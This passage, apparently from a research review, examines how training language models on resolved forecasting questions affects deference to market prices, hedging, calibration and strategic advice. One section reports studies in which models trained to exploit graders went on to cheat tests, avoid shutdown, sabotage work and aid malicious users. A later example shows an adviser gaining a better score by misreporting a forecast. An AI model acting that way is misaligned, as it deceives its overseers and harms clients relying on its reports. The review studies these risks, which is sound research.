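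Yang and colleagues also plotted forecasts against prices for markets that resolved Yes. Most forecasts were a little below the price, and the gap was most noticeable when the price was near 100%. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability as extreme as the price. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also gave less extreme forecasts than the market, but stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were sometimes slightly above prices of 50% to 60% but, like the other models' forecasts, fell below prices near 100%.

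Some of this apparent caution could be an artifact of the plot. A forecast can be at most 2 points above a price of 98%, but it can be 98 points below, so random errors alone would pull the average forecast below the price. The plot also omits markets that resolved No, so it can't show whether the models were equally reluctant to approach 0%.

Another of their experiments is evidence against general hedging. When the researchers asked separately for the probabilities of Yes and No and combined the answers, calibration improved for four of five models. They take this as a sign that models are overconfident in Yes. Hedging towards the base rate would usually make the probability of Yes too low instead, because when an event has many possible answers, most of them resolve No.

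Hedging when an outcome is nearly certain barely worsens a forecaster's score. If the right probability is 98%, a forecast of 93% adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. GPT-5 scored about as well as the market despite its caution, and had a lower calibration error. Llama 4 Scout would have scored much better if it had copied the market price in its prompt.

### Forecasts made without the price

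*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) left market prices out of the prompt and asked ten models about 150 Kalshi questions at five points between each market's opening and close. The models forecast once without web search and once with a search that returned only pages published before the forecast date.

Each model's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's. A score of 0 means the model matched the market, a positive score means it did better, and −1 means its Brier score was twice the market's. The table gives skill scores for five of the models, all using search, grouped by how certain the market was.

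| Model | Price under 10% or over 90% | 10–30% or 70–90% | 30–40% or 60–70% | 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.69 | −0.19 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.07 | −0.43 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.83 | −0.37 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Grok 4.1-fast | −0.91 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.50 | −0.86 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Seven of the ten models beat the market when the crowd was divided, though Grok's margin was negligible. None did when the crowd was nearly certain. The results have no confidence intervals, and each question appears up to five times, so small differences between models mean little.

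Claude's skill score of +0.30 on divided markets is hard to reconcile with a habit of hedging everywhere. A market priced near 50% has a Brier score of about 0.25, which puts Claude's at about 0.175. A calibrated forecaster would have to give probabilities of around 77% or 23% to score that well.

On near-certain markets, Claude was typically much less confident than the market. If a price of 5% was right, the market's expected Brier score was 0.0475, and Claude's skill score implies that its own was 0.080. Forecasts about 18 percentage points from the price would produce that difference.

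Missing information accounts for some of this shortfall. At the last of the five dates, when market prices reflected the most information, search raised every model's skill score by 0.73 to 1.71. A model that hasn't found the decisive news is right to be less certain than traders who have. *TimeSeek* can't separate this information gap from hedging, because nobody measured how certain each model should have been given the evidence it found.

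Claude's strongest disagreements with the consensus also contained some information. In 81 forecasts, it differed from a near-certain price by more than 20 points, and it did better than the market in about 16 of them. A forecast that far from the price can only do better if the outcome traders thought nearly certain fails to happen. If prices were accurate, that should have happened at most about eight times. Claude seems to have noticed some cases where the crowd was too sure, but then moved much too far from the price. This is weak evidence, because the 81 forecasts may involve only a few dozen separate questions. The simulated trades in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* showed no sign of similar skill against very confident markets.

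The size of the models' errors correlated only weakly with the size of the market's, from 0.19 for Intellect-3 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1-fast. An exact copy of the market would have had a correlation of 1, so these models were not reconstructing the consensus from the news. But a low correlation doesn't prove independent judgement, because random mistakes lower it too. Intellect-3, which had the lowest correlation, did worse than the market at every level of certainty.

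### What planted opinions reveal

If a model and an expert agree, the model may have deferred to the expert, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the expert's opinion and keeping the facts the same. If the model's answer changes too, the opinion must have caused it.

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) used 8,868 stock analysts' reports. Each report opens by rating a company bullish, neutral or bearish, then discusses the company for several pages. The models gave their own rating after reading the original report, a copy without the opening sentence, or a copy with a false rating in that sentence.

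| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating removed | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Matched false rating | Most matches possible without influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

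The last column follows from the first column of percentages. When GPT-5 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of the reports. The false rating always differed from the analyst's, so GPT-5 could have reached it on its own for at most those reports. GPT-5 gave the false rating on 33.5% of reports, so the planted sentence changed its answer on at least a fifth of all reports.

Individual models matched between 11% and 60% of the false ratings, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. Agreement with the real ratings is a poor measure of deference. Gemma-7B, for example, agreed with the real ratings more often than GPT-5 did, which made it look more deferential, but it matched the false ones no more often than expected by chance. GPT-4 agreed with the real ratings slightly less often than Gemma-7B but matched nearly half of the false ones.

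An experiment like this shows that an opinion influenced a model, but not that the influence was unreasonable. A model can't detect that someone altered the rating, and a professional's conclusion is normally useful evidence. Here, though, the analysts' ratings were worth very little. Hu and Zhao classified the stocks by their later returns as 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. The analysts were right 33% of the time, while rating every stock neutral would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-5 was right on 33.0% of the reports with the rating and 33.6% without it, so the rating brought its answers closer to the analyst's without making them more accurate. Several small open models, however, were about 6 percentage points less accurate without the rating.

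Each report gives one analyst's view, not a market consensus, and the models gave ratings instead of probabilities. But a bullish or bearish rating is close to a recommendation, so of these tests, this one is the most similar to strategic advice.

### Do models react too little to news?

A forecaster can also hedge by barely changing its forecast when new evidence arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested for this using 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a Metaculus question and a later news item. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each question before and after seeing the news. The study compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period.

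They conclude that the models respond much too weakly, but their published figures don't establish this. They report that the models moved in the same direction as the crowd between 22% and 35% of the time, and they give the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. They don't report how far the models moved on average, and a large squared difference could come from moving too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

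The researchers' answer scale, which ran from 1 to 10, may also have hidden small reactions, because a model could not report a move from 60% to 65%. If a model gave the same number twice while the crowd moved slightly, they counted a failure. They also rescaled the crowd's probabilities, turning 100% into about 0.73, but did not apply the same formula to the models' answers, so the size of a model's change cannot be directly compared with the size of the crowd's.

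When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%. The two larger models tested this way tended to answer that nothing should change, which is better evidence of slow updating than the numerical forecasts are. Also giving them every earlier news item mostly made them worse, often because they forecast a rise when the crowd's forecast had not changed.

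Yuan and colleagues also told the models what the crowd was forecasting at the time, and found no improvement. Small models evidently don't always make good use of a consensus they are given.

### How much weight a market deserves

Whether deference is a fault depends on how good the market's forecast is and what the model can add to it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured this on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They added forecasts from four open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models were given the question but not the existing forecast or any news.

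The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score. Combining all four models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.4%. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The right weight for a model depends on whether its disagreements predict the existing forecast's errors. If *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome, the weight that minimizes the expected Brier score is

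λ = E[(f − g)(y − g)] / E[(f − g)²]

Suppose the model's forecast is always 10 percentage points above the market price, and the events happen 2 percentage points more often than the price implies. The formula gives the model's forecast a weight of 0.2, so the combined forecast should move a fifth of the way from the price to the model's forecast.

Tiwari and colleagues found that, when combined with market or crowd forecasts, the models' forecasts earned an average weight of 0.20 on the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. If the market price is 70% and the models forecast 50%, the combined forecast would be about 66% in the thinnest markets and 69% in the busiest. These models had no access to news, and a better-informed model would deserve more weight. But models like these would be right to stay within a point or so of a busy market's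 price.

The researchers then ran a version in which the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own.

| Measure | Existing forecast hidden | Existing forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average distance from existing forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Brier improvement available from combining | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |
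| Best weight on the models | 0.13 | 0.06 |

When the models saw the existing forecast, their own record improved, but they could add only half as much to that forecast. The same trade-off makes a record-optimizing habit harmful, but here a change of prompt produced it without any training.

If the models had moved every forecast the same fraction of the way toward the existing forecast, no information would have been lost, because anyone combining the two forecasts could have compensated by giving the remaining disagreement more weight. The formula implies that the best weight would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.23. It fell to 0.06 instead, so each point of remaining disagreement was less informative than a point of the original disagreement. Tiwari and colleagues think this is consistent with imitation but don't claim that imitation alone caused it.

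The models would have scored better if they had deferred more to the existing forecast. The best weight on a model's own view was 0.13, which would have put its final forecast less than 2 points from the existing one on average, but the models stayed about 7 points away. A client who already has the market price, however, would have preferred to see the models' original forecasts.

### Competing explanations

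The best-supported explanation for why models agree with market prices is that the prompt includes the price, because Tiwari and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without it on the same questions. Seeing the price can't explain why models forecast below 98% when the price is 98%, since copying it would bring their forecasts closer to 98%.

Rational averaging explains part of both patterns. A model that has its own reasons to believe 80% and sees a price of 98% should end up between the two. But a rational forecaster would defer most where the market is strongest. In Prophet Arena, models held back most visibly from near-certain prices, and in *TimeSeek*, models did worst against the crowd on near-certain markets. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Deference to the false ratings in *Fin-Bias* is also hard to explain as rational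 averaging, because the rest of each report usually supported a different rating and a careful reader should have noticed the conflict. GPT-5 did resist the false rating on about two-thirds of the reports.

General training for caution, which Halawi and colleagues suspected had affected their own system, would explain why models are reluctant to forecast near 0% or 100%. Developers train assistants to acknowledge uncertainty, and a model might do so even when a question is practically settled. Such training less clearly explains why Claude moved boldly away from the middle when the crowd was divided, or why several models were overconfident in Yes. If caution is responsible, it seems to affect mainly extreme forecasts.

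Models may also have picked up these habits from human text. People seldom write that something is 99% likely, and experts often avoid unwelcome conclusions. Only 26 of the 8,868 analysts' reports in *Fin-Bias* gave a bearish rating. If so, a model should already show the habits after learning to predict text, before any training as an assistant. None of these studies tested the same model at both stages, which would help separate the influence of human text from that of later training.

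### What this implies about forecasting training

These experiments show that deference and hedging can appear in models with no known forecasting training. They can't show that training on resolved questions causes either habit, because none of them compares a model before and after such training. A trained forecaster that follows the market, or avoids probabilities near 0% and 100%, may have done so before training. A before-and-after comparison should show the market price both times or neither time, since seeing it can change a model's forecasts without any training.

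The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues also suggests that training might increase deference when models can see an existing forecast. Their models stayed further from that forecast than was best for their scores, so a reward based on outcomes would encourage them to move closer to it. Whether this also removed useful disagreement would depend on how well the models learned to tell good reasons for disagreeing from bad ones. Afifi and colleagues trained a model without access to prices, and seeing prices helped it about as much after training as before.

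Training can also reduce deference. Hu and Zhao used preference training to tune small open models on pairs of answers to the same analyst report. The preferred answer disregarded the analyst's opinion and reasoned towards the rating that later returns justified, while the rejected answer followed the analyst. They report that the trained models deferred less and predicted returns more accurately. This training also used outcomes, but it explicitly penalized following the analyst, which an ordinary Brier reward does not do.

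## Whether forecasting training changes behaviour on other tasks

A habit learned in forecasting matters for strategic advice only if it appears outside forecasting. Researchers have tested trained AI forecasters on other kinds of questions, on events years away and on ordinary exams, but there is less evidence for tasks that are less like the training. So far, how a model states its confidence seems to transfer more easily than its skill at predicting events.

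### From yes-or-no questions to other formats

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, their software drew on a pool of 72 websites to produce about 500 yes-or-no questions due to resolve the next day. The models had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. A day later, the software looked up the outcomes, and the researchers updated the models using GRPO with a Brier reward. In a five-day check, the software failed to find about 36% of the outcomes on time and discarded those questions. At that rate, the eight days of training used roughly 2,600 questions.

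Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day when the researchers tested every version on the same 500 questions. The models also improved in most subject areas. But the software spread the training questions across those subjects by design, so this doesn't show that the training helped with unfamiliar subjects.

The test of other formats is more informative. It had up to 50 questions a day, including yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options, and questions with numerical answers. Topics included which words Google would use on its next earnings call and the price of a type of pig in China. All three models scored higher after training, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

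These daily scores are noisy. A quarter of the overall score comes from at most five yes-or-no questions, so one more correct answer adds at least five points out of 100. In a separate comparison by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with web search scored 47.4 on 3 May 2026 and 21.7 two days later.

The numerical questions also reward a very simple habit. An answer v̂ earns

1 − ((v̂ − v) / 3σ)²

where v is the true value and σ is the standard deviation of the last eight values, including the true one. Negative scores count as 0. If a price moves randomly from day to day, repeating the previous day's price earns about 0.89 on average. Six leading general models averaged only 0.05 to 0.19 on these questions. A small model could therefore gain a lot by learning to look up the latest figure and repeat it. That is sound forecasting for tomorrow's pig price, but a model that expected everything to stay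 as it is would give poor advice about a plan to change something.

Training may also have taught the models to look for the consensus. Their searches could return prices from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and Han and colleagues leave open how those prices affect the models' behaviour. Comparing how often the models consulted these markets before and after training would show whether the models had learned to rely on them.

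Chandak and colleagues found much less transfer between formats. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each. One copy was trained on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Manifold, another on questions with short written answers, and the third on half of each. The table shows each copy's Brier score on new short-answer questions, in the version where higher is better and a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

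| Training questions | Score on short-answer questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Short-answer only | 0.086 |

Training on yes-or-no questions barely improved the model's answers to short-answer questions, and training only on short-answer questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues trained their final model, OpenForecaster-8B, on about 52,000 short-answer questions followed by 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and found it important to keep the two kinds in separate batches.

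The two studies' results may differ because their models had to learn different things. The *FutureWorld* models did their own searching, and better searching helps with any question format. Chandak and colleagues supplied the news passages, so their models could improve only at interpreting them, thinking of possible answers and judging how likely each one was. Choosing between Yes and No gives little practice at thinking of answers.

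The gains also varied by subject. On 20 world-news questions from the Guardian, OpenForecaster-8B's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3%. On 37 sports questions it stayed at 43.2%, and on 30 football questions it fell slightly. These samples are too small to show which subjects benefit. But they don't suggest a general forecasting skill that improves all subjects equally, and strategic advice differs from the training questions much more than football does.

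### Consistency on questions reaching to 2028

Researchers can't yet score forecasts about 2028, but they can check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives a law a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Chandak and colleagues used ten such checks, developed by Daniel Paleka and his co-authors, to compare OpenForecaster-8B with Qwen3-8B, which had no forecasting training. Neither model received news articles.

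The OpenForecaster team measured inconsistency in two ways. The first is roughly the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts, and its average fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a 15% improvement. The second compares the inconsistency with what random variation in the model's answers would produce, and it fell from 0.172 to 0.165, a 4% improvement. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results and the team's post about the model both give the smaller figures.

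A model can pass many of these checks without using any information about the events. The table gives results on the profit measure, where lower is better. Its last column shows whether a forecaster that answered 20% to every question would pass.

| What consistent forecasts must satisfy | Before training | After training | Would a constant 20% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question does not change its probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | Yes |
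| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 0.010 | 0.003 | Yes |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | Yes |
| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.022 | 0.019 | Yes |
| "A and B" plus "A or B" equals A plus B | 0.033 | 0.025 | Yes |
| A equals its average over whether B happens | 0.041 | 0.034 | Yes |
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | No |
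| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.040 | 0.027 | No |
| "A and B" equals A times "B, given A" | 0.039 | 0.033 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | No |

On the six checks that a forecaster would pass by always answering 20%, the trained model's average inconsistency fell by about 31%. On the other four, the average did not change, because a large increase on the "not A" check cancelled the improvements on the other three. The pattern is similar on the other measure, which fell by 13% on the six checks and rose by 4% on the four.

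A drift towards a low base rate could produce this pattern. A model that gives most proposed events a low probability will tend to give low probabilities to both "the law will pass" and "the law will not pass", although the two should add up to 100%. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the model also improved by about a third on the "B but not A" check, which a constant forecaster would fail, and totals above 100% would count against it as much as totals below. Comparing the average and spread of its forecasts before and after training would help show whether it had drifted.

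Chandak and colleagues cite Paleka and co-authors' finding that models with more consistent forecasts also tend to forecast better. That correlation makes consistency a useful check on questions without outcomes. But training that improves consistency may not improve judgement, because a model can easily be consistent by giving every question a similar answer. Such answers wouldn't help a client compare two strategies for 2028.

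### Calibration on exams

Chandak and colleagues also gave OpenForecaster-8B three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The model answered without looking anything up and stated its confidence. They report better calibration on all three tests after training, and an earlier abstract of theirs also reports fewer false claims on SimpleQA. These results are the clearest evidence that training on resolved questions changes behaviour on tasks outside forecasting.

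The change could be valuable. Chandak and colleagues suggest having the model answer "I do not know" whenever its stated confidence is below 10%, which would remove many false claims. An adviser would also be more useful if it could identify which of its facts were doubtful.

But calibration can improve even if a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 40% of exam questions correctly and assigns 80% confidence to every answer. If training changes that confidence to 40%, its calibration becomes perfect and its average Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.24. It still gives the same answers, and readers can't use its confidence to judge which ones to trust. The rule about saying "I do not know" wouldn't help either, because the model's confidence never falls below 10%.

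An example from Chandak and colleagues shows the same thing happening on a forecast. They asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence, mainly because of an article about a tariff on Samsung phones. Halfway through the published sequence, it was 60% confident in South Korea. Later its reasoning favoured China, and its score implies a confidence of 30%. The model never chose the right answer, India, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

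The lower confidence was an improvement, because the articles had never justified 85%. Chandak and colleagues describe this as learning to hedge, but it isn't hedging in the sense used here. In another of their examples, the model did learn to read more carefully. The question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors, and the background mentioned the Secretary of State. The untrained model was about 95% confident in Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security. The trained model gave 70% to the correct answer, Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. A calibration figure can't show how much of an improvement comes from lower confidence and how much from more careful reading.

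Better calibration on other tasks may not require training on forecasting. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on factual and mathematical questions, rewarding both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. Calibration improved on other datasets too, while ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers made it worse. Chandak and colleagues show that Damani and colleagues' reward is the same as their own Brier-only reward for short answers. The improvement on exams may therefore come from rewarding well-calibrated confidence, whatever the questions are about. To find out what forecasting adds, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same reward, one on questions about future events and the other on questions about established facts.

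The same reward also made the model guess less often in forecasts. It answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% under the reward that added a point for correct answers. Since calibration carries over to exams, the tendency not to guess might too. Counting non-answers on SimpleQA after each kind of training would test this directly. Asking the two versions to list possible strategies would come closer to testing whether the training changes the advice they give.

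### From good forecasts to good decisions

Exams and forecasting questions have short answers that software can mark. Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and strategic advice is hard to grade for the same reason. None of the experiments discussed so far had a model write a plan or assess a policy both before and after forecasting training. The closest human comparison comes from investing, where researchers can score both forecasts and decisions against outcomes.

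The M6 competition, which began in 2022, asked entrants to forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank against one another and to submit investments in the same assets. The organisers, Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues, reported only a limited connection between the forecasts and the investment decisions. Xu and colleagues cite M6 to illustrate the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

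Investing is an unusually hard test of that connection. Relative returns are difficult to predict, so luck affects both results, and a good portfolio depends on how assets move together as well as on how each is likely to perform. M6 shows that people who produce a forecast may not base their decision on it, or may need other skills to do so well, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for decisions. In the Polymarket trading simulation in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, by contrast, a fixed rule turned each forecast into a bet, and the trained models' better forecasts brought larger profits.

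The Brier score itself has an exact connection to decisions. Suppose a client can take a precaution that costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent. The client should take it if the chance of the loss is greater than c. If the forecast p is wrong, the client may pay c for a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, or may skip one that would have saved 1 − c. Averaging this waste over every value of c from 0 to 1 gives

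(1 − p)² / 2 if the event happens, and p² / 2 if it does not

This is half the Brier score, so a model with a better Brier score would support better decisions on average for clients whose values of c were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An individual client has only one probability threshold for investing. If a venture pays back ten times its stake when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, it is worth backing, on average, when its chance of success is above 10%. If the evidence supports 12% and the model forecasts 4%, the expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0064, but the client turns down an investment with an expected profit of 20% of the stake. If the evidence supports 60% and the model forecasts 40%, the penalty rises by 0.04, more than six times as much, but the client invests either way.

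A forecasting record can improve while the decisions that matter most to a particular client get worse. Researchers could measure this by scoring forecasts with each client's threshold for acting, if they knew it. For an open-ended strategic problem, someone would also have to identify the options before there was anything to forecast.

### What models learn from flawed rewards

The least direct evidence concerns training that changes a model's general character. If rewarding one narrow behaviour can change how a model behaves on almost every task, a forecasting reward might affect the advice it gives, even though forecasting and giving advice have little in common.

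*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training models to exploit grading on some tasks changes their behaviour on others. The researchers trained several models on more than a thousand small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, with example answers that exploited a weakness in the stated grading method instead of doing the task well. The models then exploited grading methods in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the training data covered neither. The models learned from prepared examples rather than by trial and error, and the researchers called their evidence preliminary.

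Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage work. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. This set-up was also partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks where they worked.

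These studies give reason to doubt that a habit learned on one task will stay confined to it. The conversational tests in Anthropic's study also show why a trained forecaster's behaviour on one kind of task may not reliably predict its behaviour on another. If the effects of forecasting training also depended on the setting, a model might answer short questions about a business plan without unusual caution, then reject every unconventional option when asked to write the full strategy.

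However, hedging under a proper score differs from cheating. A model that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes exploits a flaw, against its developer's wishes. A forecaster that gives 20% when the evidence supports 30% worsens its own expected score, so it isn't exploiting a flaw, and it breaks no instruction. Its developer would want it to rely on base rates when there is little evidence. Training with a proper score therefore doesn't teach the model that it is the sort of system that deceives people.

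Another result from Anthropic's study suggests that this difference matters. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The spread to other tasks apparently depended on whether the model had learned to treat its behaviour as forbidden. If so, there is little reason to expect training on resolved questions to lead to sabotage or deception. It might still have a milder effect on other tasks, such as a general preference for cautious answers, which these two studies didn't test for.

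Answering "Unknown" comes closer to exploiting a flaw than agreeing with the market does, because the developer wanted a guess and the reward discouraged one, whereas a market-price reward directly rewards agreement. To test whether forecasting habits spread the way cheating does, researchers could give the same advice tasks to models trained with these rewards and to models trained with an ordinary Brier reward, then compare their answers.

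Chandak and colleagues published one answer in which the model reasoned about its own score. The question was which Australian state besides New South Wales would be hit by a second surge of rain and wind. Partway through training, the model noted that a high probability would help its Brier score if it was right and hurt it if it was wrong. It then wrote "I need to be honest about my confidence" and gave 60% to Victoria, the right answer. The untrained model had implicitly given about 85%. Proper scoring rules are meant to encourage this kind of honesty about confidence. A request for strategic advice comes with no scoring rule, so a model that kept reasoning this way would have to supply its own standard for a good answer.

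## How record-optimizing habits could affect strategic advice

Suppose a government asks an AI adviser whether to require a new safety test before companies release their most capable AI models. Its developer trained the adviser on resolved questions, and it has a good forecasting record. Without a direct test of how such training changes advice, the argument that it would affect the adviser's answer depends on how advice differs from forecasting and on which habits a model is likely to carry from forecasting into advice.

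### What the government needs besides a forecast

A forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and criteria for judging the answer. The government's question has none of these, so the adviser first has to think of options. The government could test every model or only the largest, pay for a public testing laboratory, make developers liable for damage, or wait a year. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies how to pay AI advisers for open-ended reports, which can include factual claims, conditional predictions, a plan, caveats and evidence. The value of such a report depends on the client's aims, so a calibrated probability provides only part of that value.

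Next, the adviser needs to estimate what would happen under each option. An ordinary forecast can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a serious incident has a 25% chance without the test and none with it, and the forecaster thinks the government is 70% likely to require the test. The correct forecast of an incident is 7.5%. A minister who took that as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate the risk by more than a factor of three, because the forecast already includes the 70% chance that the government acts.

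Asking for a separate forecast under each option doesn't fully solve this. Suppose there were 1,000 past decisions about similar tests, of which 200 involved dangerous technology and 800 involved safe technology that never caused an incident. Governments required the test in 160 of the dangerous cases and 80 of the safe ones. In dangerous cases, the test cut the chance of an incident from 50% to 20%. Yet incidents followed 13% of the decisions to require a test and only 3% of the decisions not to, because governments mostly required tests for dangerous technology. A model trained on these outcomes could correctly forecast more incidents wherever a test is required, but a government would be wrong to conclude that its own test would cause them.

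*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to estimate what loans would have returned at other interest rates. It treats accurate prediction of actual loans as necessary but not sufficient for this. Resolved questions have the same limitation because they record only what followed the choices people made. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that when an expert gives a forecast for each option, the client can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. An ordinary proper score then no longer guarantees honest reports.

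An adviser may also need to raise a question the client didn't ask. The government might learn more from asking whether companies could train their models to pass the test, or whether the test would cover models that companies use only internally. Forecasting training doesn't reward a model for noticing such questions. It can also leave the model well practised at predicting whether a policy will be adopted, which is less useful here. The Astral Codex Ten writer asked this kind of question about a US-China treaty. A 2% chance of adoption might discourage a campaigner with little money, but it is almost no help to a government deciding whether to adopt a policy within its power.

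### A hedge that reverses the decision

Suppose the test costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if an incident would otherwise happen. On average, the test is worth requiring if the chance of an incident without it is above 10%. The evidence supports 25%, but the adviser hedges towards a low base rate and says 8%. The government therefore doesn't require the test and faces an expected loss of $25 million instead of a certain cost of $10 million, so the hedge costs it $15 million on average.

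The table compares this with a hedge of the same size at a higher probability.

| Evidence supports | Adviser says | Added Brier penalty | What the government does | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 0.029 | Wrongly rejects the test | $15 million |
| 75% | 58% | 0.029 | Rightly requires the test | None |

The Brier score penalizes the two hedges equally because it doesn't measure what depends on the forecast. Under the general rule in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026), a wrong forecast that changes the decision adds a loss equal to the distance between the true probability and the decision threshold. Here, that distance is multiplied by the $100 million at stake. The distance between the forecast and the threshold doesn't affect the loss, so an adviser who said 1% would have cost the government no more than one who said 8%.

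A logarithmic score would penalize the damaging hedge about twice as heavily as the harmless one (0.132 against 0.063). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that this is because the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. A developer who expects clients to ask about rare disasters therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score, although it still doesn't use the client's actual threshold.

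The developer could instead score the decision itself. A forecast above 10% would receive a penalty of 0.1 if no incident happened, because the test was unnecessary, and a forecast of 10% or less would receive a penalty of 0.9 if one did. When the evidence supports 25%, the expected penalty is 0.075 for a forecast of 25% and 0.225 for a forecast of 8%. The difference of 0.15 matches the $15 million. But *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a serious weakness of this score for training, which is that a forecast of 11% would get the same score as one of 99%, because both are above the threshold. The model's forecast could then be of little use to a second client with a threshold of 40%.

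An adviser can help without any change to its training by stating the break-even probability next to its forecast. If the government sees that its choice depends on whether the risk is 8% or 10%, it has a reason to examine the estimate more closely. It would have much less reason if the report just called the risk low.

### Why experience may not expose the hedge

If the government follows the hedged advice and doesn't require the test, there is a 75% chance that nothing happens and the adviser appears to have been right. If another adviser says 25% and the government requires the test, it pays $10 million, and when no incident follows, nobody can tell whether the test prevented one. A government that judged advisers by experience would usually think better of the one that hedged.

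Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, analyses a related problem in which a decision-maker and a rival adviser each repeatedly choose an option, but observers see only the results of the decision-maker's choices. One is better informed, and both care only about being judged the better informed. If they choose at the same time, a scoring system can identify the better-informed one in the long run. But when there are two options, no such system can also guarantee more than half the benefit of good decisions, and choosing at random would already achieve half.

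Babichenko's own scoring system shows how this happens. When there are two options, it rewards the decision-maker for matching the adviser's choice and the adviser for choosing differently, and the stakes are higher when the result is better. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the decision-maker ends up choosing the better option only one time in ten.

Forecasting doesn't have this conflict, since tests that compare two forecasters can usually identify the better one while encouraging both to be as accurate as they can. Babichenko's results assume rivals who care only about winning, which doesn't describe a model trained with an ordinary Brier reward. They apply more directly to companies that compete to sell advice, which have a reason to release whichever version of a model looks best to clients.

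Scoring an adviser's forecasts for accuracy can create another bad incentive if those forecasts influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example that fits the government's choice. Suppose one version of the test has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model and another has a 25% chance. If the adviser is honest, the government picks the better version, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser falsely says 20% for the better version, the government picks the worse one. The adviser's honest 25% forecast for that version has an expected score of 0.19, which is better (lower) because the result is easier to predict.

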